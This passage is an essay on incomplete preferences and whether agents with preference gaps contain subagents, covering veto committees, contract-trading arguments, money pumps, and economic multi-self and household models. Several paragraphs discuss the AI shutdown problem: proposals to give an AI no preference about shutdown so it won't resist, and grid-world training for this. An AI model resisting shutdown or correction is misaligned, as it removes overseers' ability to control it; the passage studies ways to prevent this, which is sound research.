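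One can describe her as a committee of an optimist and a pessimist, but both members want the same thing, money, so they lack the differing goals that would make them interesting as subagents. Gaps due to beliefs and gaps due to tastes can also be measured separately, at least in theory, and Karni and Vierø (2021) propose methods for eliciting the degree of each. This is useful because a gap that comes only from beliefs gives no reason to look for rival goals.

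Limited thinking can also leave preferences incomplete. Aumann doubted that rationality requires people to rank every pair of options, partly because some decisions are too complex for intuition and a person might reasonably prefer not to make them. A chess player whose only aim is to win may still be unable to rank two complicated positions.

Sometimes the values themselves can't be compared, as Raz thought was true of careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Some philosophers think instead that one career is better or that the two are equal, but that we can't tell which. John Broome and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness in words like "better". Chang argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called being on a par, which she thinks holds between Mozart and Michelangelo in creativity. None of these accounts mentions subagents, and under any of them a single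 person could be unable to decide.

Attachment to what one already has may be the most common cause. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) lists status quo bias and the endowment effect, the tendency to value things more once one owns them, among the sources of incompleteness. The pizza eater might like both pizzas equally but need $2 to make up for the nuisance of swapping. He would then refuse a dollar to switch in either direction, just like the committee.

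Real groups also produce gaps in preference. Dubra and colleagues give the example of a coalition, which may prefer one outcome to another only when all its members do. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan 2022) includes multiple selves in a list of sources of incompleteness, along with uncertainty about one's own tastes, differences in how a choice is framed, and cases where preferences are incomplete only from the point of view of a planner who doesn't fully know them. Because a gap has so many possible sources, finding one raises the probability of subagents a little at most.

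### Hidden state and the road to New York

Wentworth thinks gaps in preferences matter mainly because of path dependence, which means that a system's choices depend on how it reached its current state. In his example, a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The traveller seems to contradict himself if the options are just the two cities.

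Wentworth removes the cycle by adding a hidden state. He splits New York into "New York, having come from DC" and "New York, having come from Philadelphia", which look the same from outside. The traveller's preferences among the new states are incomplete, because nobody can go directly from one New York to the other and so the traveller has no preference between them. The committee theorem then applies as before.

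Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Suppose some traders want mostly shares and others mostly bonds. Past price movements determine which group has more money, so the market may hold different portfolios on two days when prices are the same. In general, no single utility function describes such a market, so economists say it has no representative agent. The hidden state is the distribution of wealth. The market has no preference between distributions because its traders will never agree to redistribute their money.

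Path dependence alone does not show that a system contains subagents. The market makes the subagent picture attractive because it does consist of agents, but we know that from seeing the traders, not from the path dependence. An ordinary thermostat is also path-dependent. At 20 degrees, it may be heating or not, depending on whether the room has been cooling down or warming up, and its hidden state is just the position of a switch. Wentworth's traveller only needs to remember one fact about his journey. Human behaviour is highly path-dependent, as Wentworth says, but people also have memories, habits and moods, and any of these could account for it.

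### What the theorem excludes

The theorem does exclude paying to trade in a circle, as Wentworth told his commenter. If a person pays a little to trade A for B, then B for C, then C for A, no committee with vetoes could have approved all three trades. Each member would have to be at least as well off after every trade, but they would all end up back with A and less money.

Hidden states make the exclusion of cycles weaker than it seems. Suppose the person goes round three times and then refuses to continue. His choices depend on how many laps he has done, so by Wentworth's method we can treat A on the first lap and A on the second lap as different states. No state then recurs, so there is no cycle, and some committee would approve all his trades. To call him foolish, we must assume that A is the same thing to him on every lap, which is a claim about what he cares about that his trades alone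 don't establish.

A single agent with gaps in its preferences can also avoid bad trades without a committee. Suppose it has A, and someone offers it B, which it can't rank against A, and then A−, which is slightly worse than A but also unranked against B. An agent that switches freely between unranked options might end up with A−. A committee with vetoes avoids this by keeping A. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a different solution, in which the agent compares whole plans and never picks one that is strictly worse than another available plan. Such an agent may take B, but it will then refuse A−. This is a rare case in which behaviour distinguishes two proposals, since Petersen's agent sometimes moves between unranked options and a committee with vetoes never does. But the difference shows only whether an agent follows the veto rule, and a single agent with Bewley's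 inertia would behave the same way as a real committee.

The theorem does not specify how the agent is implemented. The pizza table could describe a program that stores two scores for each pizza and accepts a swap when neither score falls. It could also describe a kitchen with two cooks, one devoted to pepperoni and the other to mushrooms, who can each veto any change to the order. Only the kitchen contains subagents, and the cooks might start making deals if they got tired of vetoing each other.

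## What real committee members could do: make contracts

Two cooks who can veto each other's pizzas can avoid a stalemate if one allows mushrooms today in return for pepperoni tomorrow. Two columns of numbers can't make such a deal, so dealmaking looks like a promising way to tell a real committee from a description of one.

Wentworth left such deals out of his 2019 argument. In his model of a financial market, traders could exchange goods but not sign contracts about future exchanges. The AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that this was a mistake, and Wentworth worked out the consequences with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?*. They nearly reversed the earlier conclusion, arguing that members with vetoes have a reason to trade them away, and that if they keep doing so, the committee ends up acting like a single agent with a single utility function.

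### Trading vetoes

In their example, John and David must share a pizza, and value the options as follows:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

They start with one pizza and get a few chances to exchange it for another, chosen at random. They accept only if both prefer the new one.

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But some evenings end with mushroom because John vetoed anchovy, and others end with anchovy because David vetoed pepperoni. So they agree on a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni.

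Suppose this shifts a probability q from mushroom to anchovy, and the same q from anchovy to pepperoni. The changes in expected utility are:

- David: q(3 − 1) + q(2 − 3) = 2q − q = q
- John: q(1 − 2) + q(3 − 1) = −q + 2q = q

Each gains twice as much from the concession he receives as he loses from the one he makes. The chance of getting anchovy, the pizza they disagree about, stays the same. On some evenings they now get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both of them want.

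The two shifts won't usually be equal. Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and get one offer. If they have mushroom, the offer has a 20% chance of being anchovy. If they have anchovy, it has a 60% chance of being pepperoni. The contract then moves 10% of the probability from mushroom to anchovy but 30% from anchovy to pepperoni. David gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, so he won't sign.

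Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. John gives up his veto for certain, while David has a one-in-three chance of giving up his, decided by a random draw when they sign. Both expected shifts are now 10%, and each man expects to gain 0.1.

### From one contract to a single utility function

The trick works whenever the committee prefers option B to option A but can't rank option C against either. Wentworth and Lorell call this strong incompleteness. In the example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. Raz's choice between law and the clarinet is another case, if a slightly higher legal salary doesn't settle it.

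A suitable contract always exists. The committee can adopt a preference for C over A with probability p, and a preference for B over C with probability r. Raising p makes C more common, and raising r makes it less common. Both start at 1. If C is now more common than it was without a contract, the committee lowers p until C returns to its original frequency. If C is less common, it lowers r instead. The frequency changes continuously, so some value restores it exactly. The net effect is a shift from A to B, which every member welcomes. This contract is better than none, though it may not be the best possible.

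If no three options stand in this relation, the committee already looks like a utility maximiser. Whenever X is unranked against Y, and Y against Z, X must also be unranked against Z, or the three would be strongly incomplete. The options therefore fall into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a clear order between groups. Number the groups from worst to best, and the numbers serve as utilities. (One has to treat options in the same group as tied, and assume that the committee needs some small incentive to swap one for another.)

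As long as the committee's preferences are strongly incomplete, there is another contract that all its members would sign. They can therefore keep making contracts until the committee acts like a single maximiser, unless the bargaining breaks down first.

Most economists deny that real markets have a representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell argue that if these economists are right, traders are missing out on gains, and someone could charge for arranging the missing contracts. But those contracts might cost more to arrange than they would bring in.

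### What the argument takes for granted

The paper presents its argument as a sketch and lists several problems with it. One is that a pizza can be worth having because it can be traded for another. If the neighbourhood is full of vegetarians eager to trade their sausage pizza for mushroom, John and David should want mushroom, although neither likes it much. Its value falls as the last chance to trade approaches, or if they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. To handle this, a contract has to be a policy that adapts to changing circumstances rather than a fixed ranking of pizzas.

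A more serious problem is that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract, but when they trade, they accept or refuse each pizza as if no further offers were coming. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is inconsistent, but think it can be realistic, because a far-sighted designer, or a process such as evolution, might set a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance.

Members may also hold different beliefs. If David expects many offers of pepperoni and John expects few, there may be no probabilities that make the contract attractive to both. But different beliefs make new deals possible, such as bets and insurance.

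The contract also has to be binding. Otherwise, John could get a pepperoni pizza one evening because David conceded, then veto anchovy as usual the next. People can hold each other to a contract by appealing to friendship or to a court. Anyone who thinks that parts of a mind make contracts has to explain what makes the parts keep them.

### Planning instead of signing

The argument mattered to Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, because he had proposed building AI systems with incomplete preferences. He hoped that an AI with no preference about when it shuts down wouldn't resist being shut down. If agents with incomplete preferences tend to complete them, his proposal may not work.

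Thornley replied that the contract only fixes a problem caused by a short-sighted veto rule. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know that they will be offered anchovy and then, if they take it, pepperoni. Under the veto rule, John refuses the anchovy, so they are stuck with mushroom instead of getting pepperoni. An agent that compares whole sequences of trades accepts the anchovy, because one sequence ends in pepperoni, which is better than mushroom on both scales. It may then keep the anchovy or trade it for pepperoni. This agent avoids the loss without a contract and still doesn't rank anchovy against pepperoni.

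This also works when the later offer is uncertain. Suppose that, once they have the anchovy, there is a 60% chance that someone will offer pepperoni. Taking the anchovy and swapping it if possible is worth 2.4 to David and 2.2 to John, while keeping the mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John, so a far-sighted agent won't keep the mushroom. If the chance is 40%, the plan is worth 2.6 to David but only 1.8 to John. The agent may then keep the mushroom without passing up anything better on both scales.

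An agent that can't see ahead does lose out, but it has no reason to sign a contract because it doesn't know what it is missing. A far-sighted agent doesn't need one. The remaining case is a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted designer. I think Wentworth and Lorell's argument holds there, but it then supports a conclusion about what designers would do, not what the agent's own parts would do.

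In his 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley recommends that agents with gaps in their preferences never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. This policy never requires a far-sighted agent to act against its preferences, provided those preferences are transitive. Suppose the policy forced the agent to take C when it preferred B. That would happen only if B were worse than some option A that the agent had already turned down. Since C is worse than B, it would also be worse than A. Every option on that path would then be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would not have turned A down.

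In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. He considers someone who can't rank an apple against an orange. She may keep the apple, or give it up for a choice between taking the orange and paying a small amount to get the apple back. Under Thornley's policy, once she has given up the free apple, she mustn't pay for it. Gustafsson objects that the free apple is a sunk cost by then, and that only the options still open to her should guide her choice. He thinks the mistake is in her first step, and argues that rational preferences have no gaps.

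The case for subagents doesn't depend on whether memory may rationally break a tie. An ordinary person can remember turning down a free apple and refuse on principle to pay for it. She then avoids the loss with one memory and one rule, so there is no need to suppose that she contains two subagents.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* turns this kind of reply into theorems. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never forgoes a sure gain. He proves that an agent following his rule of comparing whole plans is invulnerable, even when it is uncertain what will happen. Wentworth had worried that small diagrams of two or three choices are a poor model of the world, but the proofs hold for decision problems of any finite size. (The journal *Theory and Decision* has accepted a paper by Petersen on choice without completeness.)

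Petersen shows that an agent won't gradually lose its gaps as each choice commits it further, as long as no unforeseen options turn up. If they do, some gaps may close, but never all. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none from different classes. However many choices it faces, it can still choose arbitrarily among at least one option from each class.

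Wentworth objected that, as he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete, which Thornley's proposal needs to avoid. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't conclude that it prefers hay, since it might go for the water next time. That seems right about the mule's preferences, but Wentworth was asking whether an AI that had set off towards keeping its off switch unpressed would resist anyone who tried to press it. Petersen agrees that his rule alone doesn't settle that, and Thornley's proposal adds further conditions to address it.

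Researchers have since tried to train such gaps into machines. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press buttons that make the game last longer. The reward encourages an agent to collect as many coins as it can in a game of any given length, but to make every length equally likely. The aim is an agent that has preferences between games of the same length but not between games of different lengths. The design has no members or vetoes, and the agent is supposed to choose between lengths at random, whereas a veto committee would stick with what it has.

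### Deals that need two parties

The pizza contract could appeal to a single person as well as to a committee, so agreeing to it wouldn't show that someone is made of subagents. Suppose Anna is a single person with incomplete tastes that both columns of the table describe, and she knows that she will be short-sighted when the offers come. The contract is better on both scales, so by her own standards she should want to bind herself to it. A commenter on Petersen's post similarly argued that an agent needn't be built from subagents to notice that its preferences split into several rankings and to trade them off against each other.

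Petersen disagreed, because an agent that follows his rule has nothing to gain from such a trade. He asked for an example in which the agent itself, and not just the negotiating subagents, strictly prefers the commitment. Members can want a deal that the agent as a whole has no preference for. Suppose only two acceptable plans are left, one ending in anchovy and the other in pepperoni. Anna can toss a coin and has no reason to load it. David would like to load it towards anchovy and John towards pepperoni, and each might offer the other something for his consent.

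Real committee members can also make side payments. Under the contract that David refused, he would lose 0.1 and John would gain 0.5. If each of them values $10 at one point, John can pay David $3 to sign. Each then gains 0.2, twice what he expected from the randomised contract. Anna can't do this, because paying herself $3 leaves her with the same amount of money.

Real committee members could also bet against each other. Suppose David thinks there is an 80% chance that someone will offer them pepperoni tonight, and John thinks the chance is 20%. If they bet $10 on it at even odds, each expects to win $6 on average. Bewley's undecided investor can't gain this way, because if she bet with herself, she would have to pay her own winnings.

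So separate interests create motives that a gap does not. These motives are hard to recognise inside one head, where nobody can see a payment being made. Suppose the student's planner and sleeper agree that she will get up early before exams and sleep late on Saturdays. A student with no subagents who cared about both work and sleep might well choose the same timetable, so the timetable isn't evidence of a deal.

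Better evidence would come from what each side does when it believes the other has broken the agreement. In a hypothetical test, an experimenter would change the sleeper's record of last Saturday to show an early start instead of a lie-in, while leaving the student just as rested and the planner's information correct. If the student then began to oversleep before exams but kept planning as before, it would look very much as though one party was retaliating against the other, whereas a student who had merely settled on a sensible timetable would have nobody to retaliate against.

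Bluffing between parts would be even stronger evidence that they are real. Negotiators often exaggerate how much a concession would hurt them, and sometimes this loses them a deal that both sides would have liked. To bluff, a part must know something that the other part doesn't, and Price could not find this kind of privacy in Plato's soul. A failure to reach an obviously good deal would be weaker evidence, since a single agent can also miss opportunities through short-sightedness.

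*Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) proposes a way to test whether someone's choices are consistent with maximising an incomplete preference, even if the observer sees only some of the options the person would be willing to choose. The paper uses the test to compare the complete and incomplete models on three existing experiments. Such a test could support the claim that a person's preferences have gaps, but not the claim that committee members bargain over them.

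### After the bargaining

Suppose John and David have signed the randomised contract, and the draw went against David. They now rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Scoring the pizzas 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, in that order, describes every choice they make between them. If the draw had gone the other way, anchovy and pepperoni would remain unranked, but as long as these five pizzas were the only options, we could treat the two as tied and again use a single set of scores. In either case, an observer who arrived after the signing would see nothing to suggest that two people were choosing.

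An observer might be able to detect the members again if circumstances changed. If offers of pepperoni became much more common than anyone had expected, David would want to renegotiate, whereas a person who simply liked pizzas in that order would have no reason to. But if the contract is binding whatever happens, David can't reopen it, and the observer would have to look inside the house to tell the two cases apart.

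In 2019, Wentworth took gaps in human preferences as a sign of subagents in constant negotiation. But if the 2023 argument is right, subagents that negotiated well would have closed those gaps, at least where a deal was possible. Gaps that last for years suggest either that there are no such subagents or that they are bad at making deals, perhaps because they are short-sighted or can't hold each other to a promise. Parts of a brain might well be like that. But parts that are less able to look ahead, make promises and bargain are also less like John and David and more like modules.

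## What choices alone reveal about the number of deciders

When economists describe one person as several, they are usually studying self-control. Their evidence is mostly people's choices, such as taking a smaller reward now over a larger one later, or picking a restaurant that doesn't serve the dish they are trying to avoid. Their models therefore give a good idea of how much choices can reveal about the number of deciders in one person.

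### Selves at different times

Suppose a woman can have $50 on a certain date or $100 fifteen days after it. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward of A dollars that is D days away has a present value of

V = A / (1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. Let k be 0.1. Thirty days before the first date, the $50 is worth 50/4 = $12.50 to her and the $100 is worth 100/5.5 = $18.18, so she plans to wait. When the date arrives, the $50 is worth its full amount and the $100 only 100/2.5 = $40, so she takes the $50. Her preference flips five days beforehand, when both are worth $33.33.

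Most economic models instead use exponential discounting, which reduces a reward's value by the same percentage for each day of waiting. Bringing both rewards closer by the same number of days then multiplies their values by the same factor, so the preference never flips.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie based his theory of the will on the hyperbolic curve. On his account, the woman who plans and the woman who collects have different interests and have to bargain. The earlier one can't control the later one, but each choice is evidence about future choices. If she takes the early money today, she will expect to take it next time too. Suppose she gets the same offer four times, thirty days apart, and treats today's choice as deciding all four. The four smaller rewards are worth a total of $74.64 to her today and the four larger ones $78.64, so she waits, even though she could have the first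 $50 immediately. A personal rule such as "I never take the early money" groups choices in this way. The rule wouldn't change what an exponential discounter chooses, because she would pick the same option every time without it.

This is one possible reason the parties to an inner contract would keep it. A lapse today lowers her confidence that she will wait in future, so she loses something straight away. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie calls such contracts self-enforcing and says they require neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. He concedes that incentives alone then no longer predict a unique preference, since what she does depends partly on what she expects herself to do.

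Ainslie's bargainers are one person at different times, using the same brain. They don't exist side by side, so they are not subagents. Although people talk about arguing with themselves, Ainslie grants in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* (2012) that "we experience ourselves as basically unitary". A single agent with a hyperbolic discount curve and some ability to predict her own behaviour could do everything he describes.

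### Paying to remove a temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain self-control with one agent whose preferences don't change at all. Their example is a woman who chooses a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. She thinks the vegetarian dish is better for her, but knows that she will crave a hamburger. What she has preferences about in the morning is menus, and the value of a menu A is

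U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the dishes on the menu. Here u measures how good a dish would be if it were the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. She orders the dish with the highest u + v, and the gap between its temptation value and that of the most tempting dish is the cost of resisting.

To see how this works, let the vegetarian dish have u = 10 and v = 0, and the burger u = 4 and v = 4. The possible menus are then worth:

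- vegetarian dish only: 10 + 0 − 0 = 10
- burger only: 4 + 4 − 4 = 4
- both: 10 + 0 − 4 = 6

She orders the vegetarian dish whenever she can, but having the burger on the menu makes her 4 points worse off. She would therefore give up as many as 4 points to eat somewhere that doesn't serve burgers. An ordinary utility maximiser would never give up points to remove a dish they weren't going to order.

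*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) describes the same kind of behaviour as a game between two sorts of self. A short-run self makes every choice and cares only about the present. A long-run self finds today's outcomes just as pleasant, but also cares about the future. It can alter the short-run self's preferences before a choice, though doing so makes the present less pleasant for both.

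Suppose the burger gives 4 points of immediate pleasure and the vegetarian dish gives none now but 10 points of health later. The long-run self values them at 4 and 10. Suppose also that it loses one point to self-control for each point of pleasure it makes the short-run self give up. When both dishes are on the menu, the vegetarian dish is then worth 10 − 4 = 6, which is still more than the burger. At a restaurant without burgers it is worth 10. So this diner also orders the vegetarian dish and would also give up as many as 4 points to avoid having the burger on the menu. Booking ahead is easy because the short-run self in charge in the morning doesn't care about lunch.

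Fudenberg and Levine prove that, in their model, the outcome of the game between the selves always solves a maximisation problem for one person. When the cost of self-control is proportional to the pleasure given up, the model also satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms.

Gul and Pesendorfer nevertheless describe their model quite differently from Fudenberg and Levine. Gul and Pesendorfer stress that their agent has the same preferences in the morning and at lunchtime. Fudenberg and Levine think a model with two selves fits the modular structure of the brain better, though still crudely, than an older model with a new self in every period, and they cite brain-imaging work in support. But they also say one could equally well interpret their model as a single self with two interacting subsystems. This second interpretation is the modular claim, which leaves open whether either subsystem is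 an agent.

The number of selves matters for judging whether someone is better off. In Robert Strotz's older theory, the lunchtime self has different preferences from the morning self. Taking the burger off the menu helps one self and harms the other, so we can't simply call it an improvement. For Gul and Pesendorfer's single agent, removing a temptation she would rather not face is plainly an improvement. Yet if the agent always gives in to temptation, the two theories predict the same choices. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) say that in finite settings their approach covers all the behaviour that models with changing preferences produce.

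### Do better data separate the models?

A third model gives each menu the same value as before but predicts different lunches. In *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, Bénabou and Pycia imagine a Planner and a Doer who each spend effort at lunchtime to control the order. The Doer cares only about temptation, so it has 4 points at stake. The Planner counts both u and v, which makes the vegetarian dish worth 10 and the burger 8, so it has 2 points at stake. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and in equilibrium effort is proportional to the stakes, so the Doer wins two times out of three.

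In the morning, she values the menu with both dishes at (1/3) × 10 + (2/3) × 4 = 6, as before. (The values match only if we leave the effort of the fight out of her welfare, as Bénabou and Pycia do.) But now she pays to keep the burger off the menu because she will probably eat it, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's diner pays to avoid the strain of refusing it. Someone who watched a few lunches could tell the two diners apart, but still couldn't tell how many deciders each contained, since a single decider whose cravings vary from day to day might also give in two days out of three.

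Choices from different menus can also reveal whether each additional bit of temptation is harder to resist than the last. Fudenberg and Levine take an example from *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009), in which a dieter chooses among broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream. Suppose, for illustration, that these are worth 20, 14 and 6 overall and give 0, 2 and 4 points of immediate pleasure, and that the cost of self-control is the square of the pleasure given up. With only broccoli and yogurt on the menu, broccoli is worth 20 − 4 = 16 and beats yogurt at 14. Adding ice cream lowers broccoli to 20 − 16 = 4 and yogurt to 14 − 4 = 10, so the dieter chooses yogurt. If the cost were proportional to the pleasure given up, adding ice cream would lower the value of broccoli and yogurt by the same amount, so the dieter wouldn't switch from broccoli to yogurt.

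Fudenberg and Levine prefer rising costs of self-control partly because of an experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin. Participants memorised either two or seven digits and then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When they chose from real desserts, 63% of those remembering seven digits picked cake, compared with 41% of those remembering two. When they chose from photographs, the figures were 45% and 42%, which was not a significant difference. On the dual-self account, the long-run self does the remembering and so has less capacity left for self-control. But a single person repeating seven digits may also just have less attention for reasons to eat fruit. Economists have since extended the single-agent theory to allow rising costs as well.

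Some findings would refute both the single-agent model and the two-selves model. Both imply that combining two menus can't produce one that is better than both or worse than both. Suppose a dieter doesn't know whether chocolate or crisps will tempt her this evening. She may prefer each of two cupboards, one with broccoli and chocolate and the other with broccoli and crisps, to a cupboard with all three, because the full cupboard is certain to contain the thing she craves. Her preference breaks the rule because she is uncertain about what will tempt her, and it doesn't show how many selves she has.

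The dual-self model's predictions also depended too much on the timing of decisions, and even on whether the modeller inserted extra periods in which nobody did anything. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, fixed this by letting the short-run self look slightly ahead. If short-run selves were real parts of a brain, dividing the day into smaller periods on paper could not change what they did, so it is more natural to read the early version as a convenient way of describing behaviour.

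### Enough rankings can explain anything

The models so far assume one or two selves and a particular way of combining them. An observer could perhaps start from the choices instead and work out how many selves they require. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) study how choices can be explained with several rankings, using whichever one fits the menu at hand. In a committee with vetoes, by contrast, all the rankings have to agree.

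One example comes from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner chooses chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it offers chicken, steak and frog's legs. No single ranking can explain this, because it would have to place steak both below and above chicken. Two rankings can explain it if one applies to menus with frog's legs and the other to menus without them.

In general, n − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choices at all from menus made up of n options. The proof is surprisingly short:

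1. Pick an option b that the person doesn't choose from the full menu.
2. For each other option a, write down a ranking with a first and b second. This gives n − 1 rankings.
3. If the person chooses some a other than b from a menu, the ranking with a at the top explains it.
4. If the person chooses b, the menu can't be the full one, so some option a is missing from it. In the ranking with a at the top, b is then the best option available.

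Twenty dishes can make over a million different menus, and 19 rankings of those dishes are enough to explain whatever a person orders from each menu, even if they choose at random.

The rankings this recipe produces are poor candidates for selves. Applied to the diner, with chicken as b, it gives one ranking with steak first and another with frog's legs first. The second ranking explains why he orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, so a self that likes frog's legs best would be making the choice when there are none. A much better explanation is that he likes steak but orders it only at good restaurants, and a restaurant that serves frog's legs is probably good.

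Kalai and colleagues recognise that an explanation that fits every pattern of choices is empty, so they propose taking an explanation by multiple rankings seriously only when it needs just a few. As the number of options, n, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that fewer than n − 1 rankings can explain shrinks towards zero. If a person's choices among many options needed only two rankings, that would be a real discovery about the choices.

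The smallest number of rankings that can explain a person's choices can be far higher or lower than the number of deciders. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine uses one ranking, by price, and one simple rule, but explaining those choices among 16 wines takes four rankings. For n wines, it takes log₂ n, rounded up. If a voter always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale, explaining his choices among 100 candidates takes at least 41 rankings and perhaps as many as 91. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed motives, balanced against each other every time, would explain this voter better.

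The count can also miss a motive. Imagine someone who does the most moral thing available if it meets some moral standard, and otherwise does whatever benefits her most. The description mentions two motives, but a single ranking reproduces all her choices. It puts the acts that meet the standard first, in order of morality, and the rest below them, in order of self-interest.

### Fixing the number and the rule

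Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that even knowing exactly how the selves combine their preferences typically yields no testable predictions unless the number of selves is also limited. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2012), counts the "mistakes" in a pattern of choices, roughly the departures from what a single utility maximiser would do. If the rule for combining preferences doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, at most five selves per mistake are generally enough to explain the choices. A theorist who sets no limit on the number of selves can therefore account for another mistake by adding up to five more.

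Limiting the number of selves makes the theory refutable again. At five selves per mistake, a theory with ten selves can still generally accommodate any pattern with two mistakes, so only more irregular behaviour could count against it. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves, which can't come from the choices the theory is supposed to explain.

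de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, fix both the number and the rule. They assume two selves, each with its own ranking. Each self gives every option a score, equal to the number of available options it beats, and the person chooses the option whose lower score is highest. Suppose one self wants a flat close to work and the other wants good schools. Flat A has the better schools and flat B the shorter commute, so each flat's lower score is 0 and they tie. Now add flat C, with an even shorter commute than B and even worse schools. The commuting self scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2, and the school self scores them at 2, 1 and 0. The lower scores are 0, 1 and 0, so the person chooses B.

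Experiments have often found that people are drawn to the middle option. De Clippel and Eliaz's model explains this, and also why people become keener on an option when someone adds a similar but worse one. Choices could refute this multiple-self model, because de Clippel and Eliaz state exactly which patterns of choice it allows. They can also recover the two selves' rankings from the choices, except for which self has which ranking and some details about options that don't affect the outcome.

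The same analysis applies to a person with two subagents, to two people who have to agree on a flat, and to one person who considers commute and schools herself and picks the flat that does least badly on its weaker criterion. All three would pass the test, because it detects two criteria and a way of balancing them. It doesn't show whether a person has a subagent that favours schools.

### A test on households

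The number of deciders in a household is known in advance, so researchers can check whether a test of choices detects it. The economists Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori devised such a test, based on how purchases respond to prices, in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (1998).

When wine becomes dearer, a person's money buys less, and this alone may change what she buys. To remove that effect, imagine giving her just enough extra money to afford her old basket. The remaining change is the compensated response. In symbols, the response of good i to the price of good j is

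S_ij = ∂q_i/∂p_j + q_j · ∂q_i/∂m,

where q is the quantity bought, p the price and m the total budget. If she maximises one fixed utility function, these numbers form a symmetric matrix, so that S_ij = S_ji. For example, if an extra dollar on the price of a bottle of wine makes her buy two more bottles of beer a month, an extra dollar on beer makes her buy two more bottles of wine.

Browning and Chiappori assume only one thing about how a couple decides, that the result is efficient: no other affordable basket would be better for one partner without being worse for the other. An efficient couple behaves as if it maximised

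μ · u₁ + (1 − μ) · u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the partners' utilities and μ is the first partner's influence. If μ never changed, this sum would be a utility function like any other and the matrix would be symmetric. But influence can depend on prices. Suppose the first partner drives to work. Dearer petrol reduces what that job brings home, which may weaken the driver's say and lead the couple to buy less of the driver's favourite beer. The price of beer may have no such effect on anyone's influence. Beer then responds to petrol prices for an extra reason that has no counterpart in the other direction, and the symmetry breaks.

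The couple's responses can break symmetry only in a restricted way. The extra term in each S_ij is a product, a_i · b_j, where a_i is how much purchases of good i change when influence shifts and b_j is how far the price of good j shifts it. Different prices can shift influence by different amounts, but each shift moves the basket along the same line, towards what one partner wants and away from what the other wants. The columns of extra terms are therefore all multiples of the same list of numbers, so the extra terms form a matrix of rank one. The couple's responses should then equal a symmetric matrix plus a matrix of rank one. Testing this condition requires data on at least five goods, since with fewer it holds automatically.

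Browning and Chiappori applied the test to Canadian surveys of household spending. The responses of people living alone were consistent with symmetry. Those of couples were not, but they were consistent with a symmetric matrix plus a matrix of rank one. Couples' spending also depended on which partner received the income, which it shouldn't if a couple were a single maximiser with pooled income. So a test based only on purchases distinguished homes with one person from homes with two.

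The same idea can explain some preference reversals. Suppose two partners share every reward equally and each discounts exponentially, but one multiplies value by 0.9 for each week of delay and the other by 0.5. They must choose between $100 on some date and $135 a week later. The patient partner always prefers to wait, since 0.9 × 135 is more than 100, and the impatient one never does. If they average their valuations, a week's delay multiplies value by 0.7, two weeks' by 0.53 and three weeks' by 0.427. Two weeks ahead, they value the options at $53 and $57.65 and plan to wait. When the date comes, they compare $100 with $94.50 and take the $100, even though neither partner's own preference has changed.

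Abi Adams and colleagues developed a test of this explanation in *Consume Now or Later?* (2014) and applied it to data on household spending. By treating each household as several people who could renegotiate, they could explain the observed choices without supposing that any individual's preferences changed over time. They could also estimate a separate discount rate for each member.

### Applying the household test to one head

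People living alone passed the test for a single decider, but they could still have subagents, because the test detects only shifts in influence. A planner and a sleeper with fixed shares of influence would together maximise one weighted sum, so their purchases would satisfy symmetry exactly. John and David would also pass once a binding contract had settled their dispute over pizza. Moreover, failing to reject symmetry in a survey doesn't show that it holds, since noisy data can hide a small departure.

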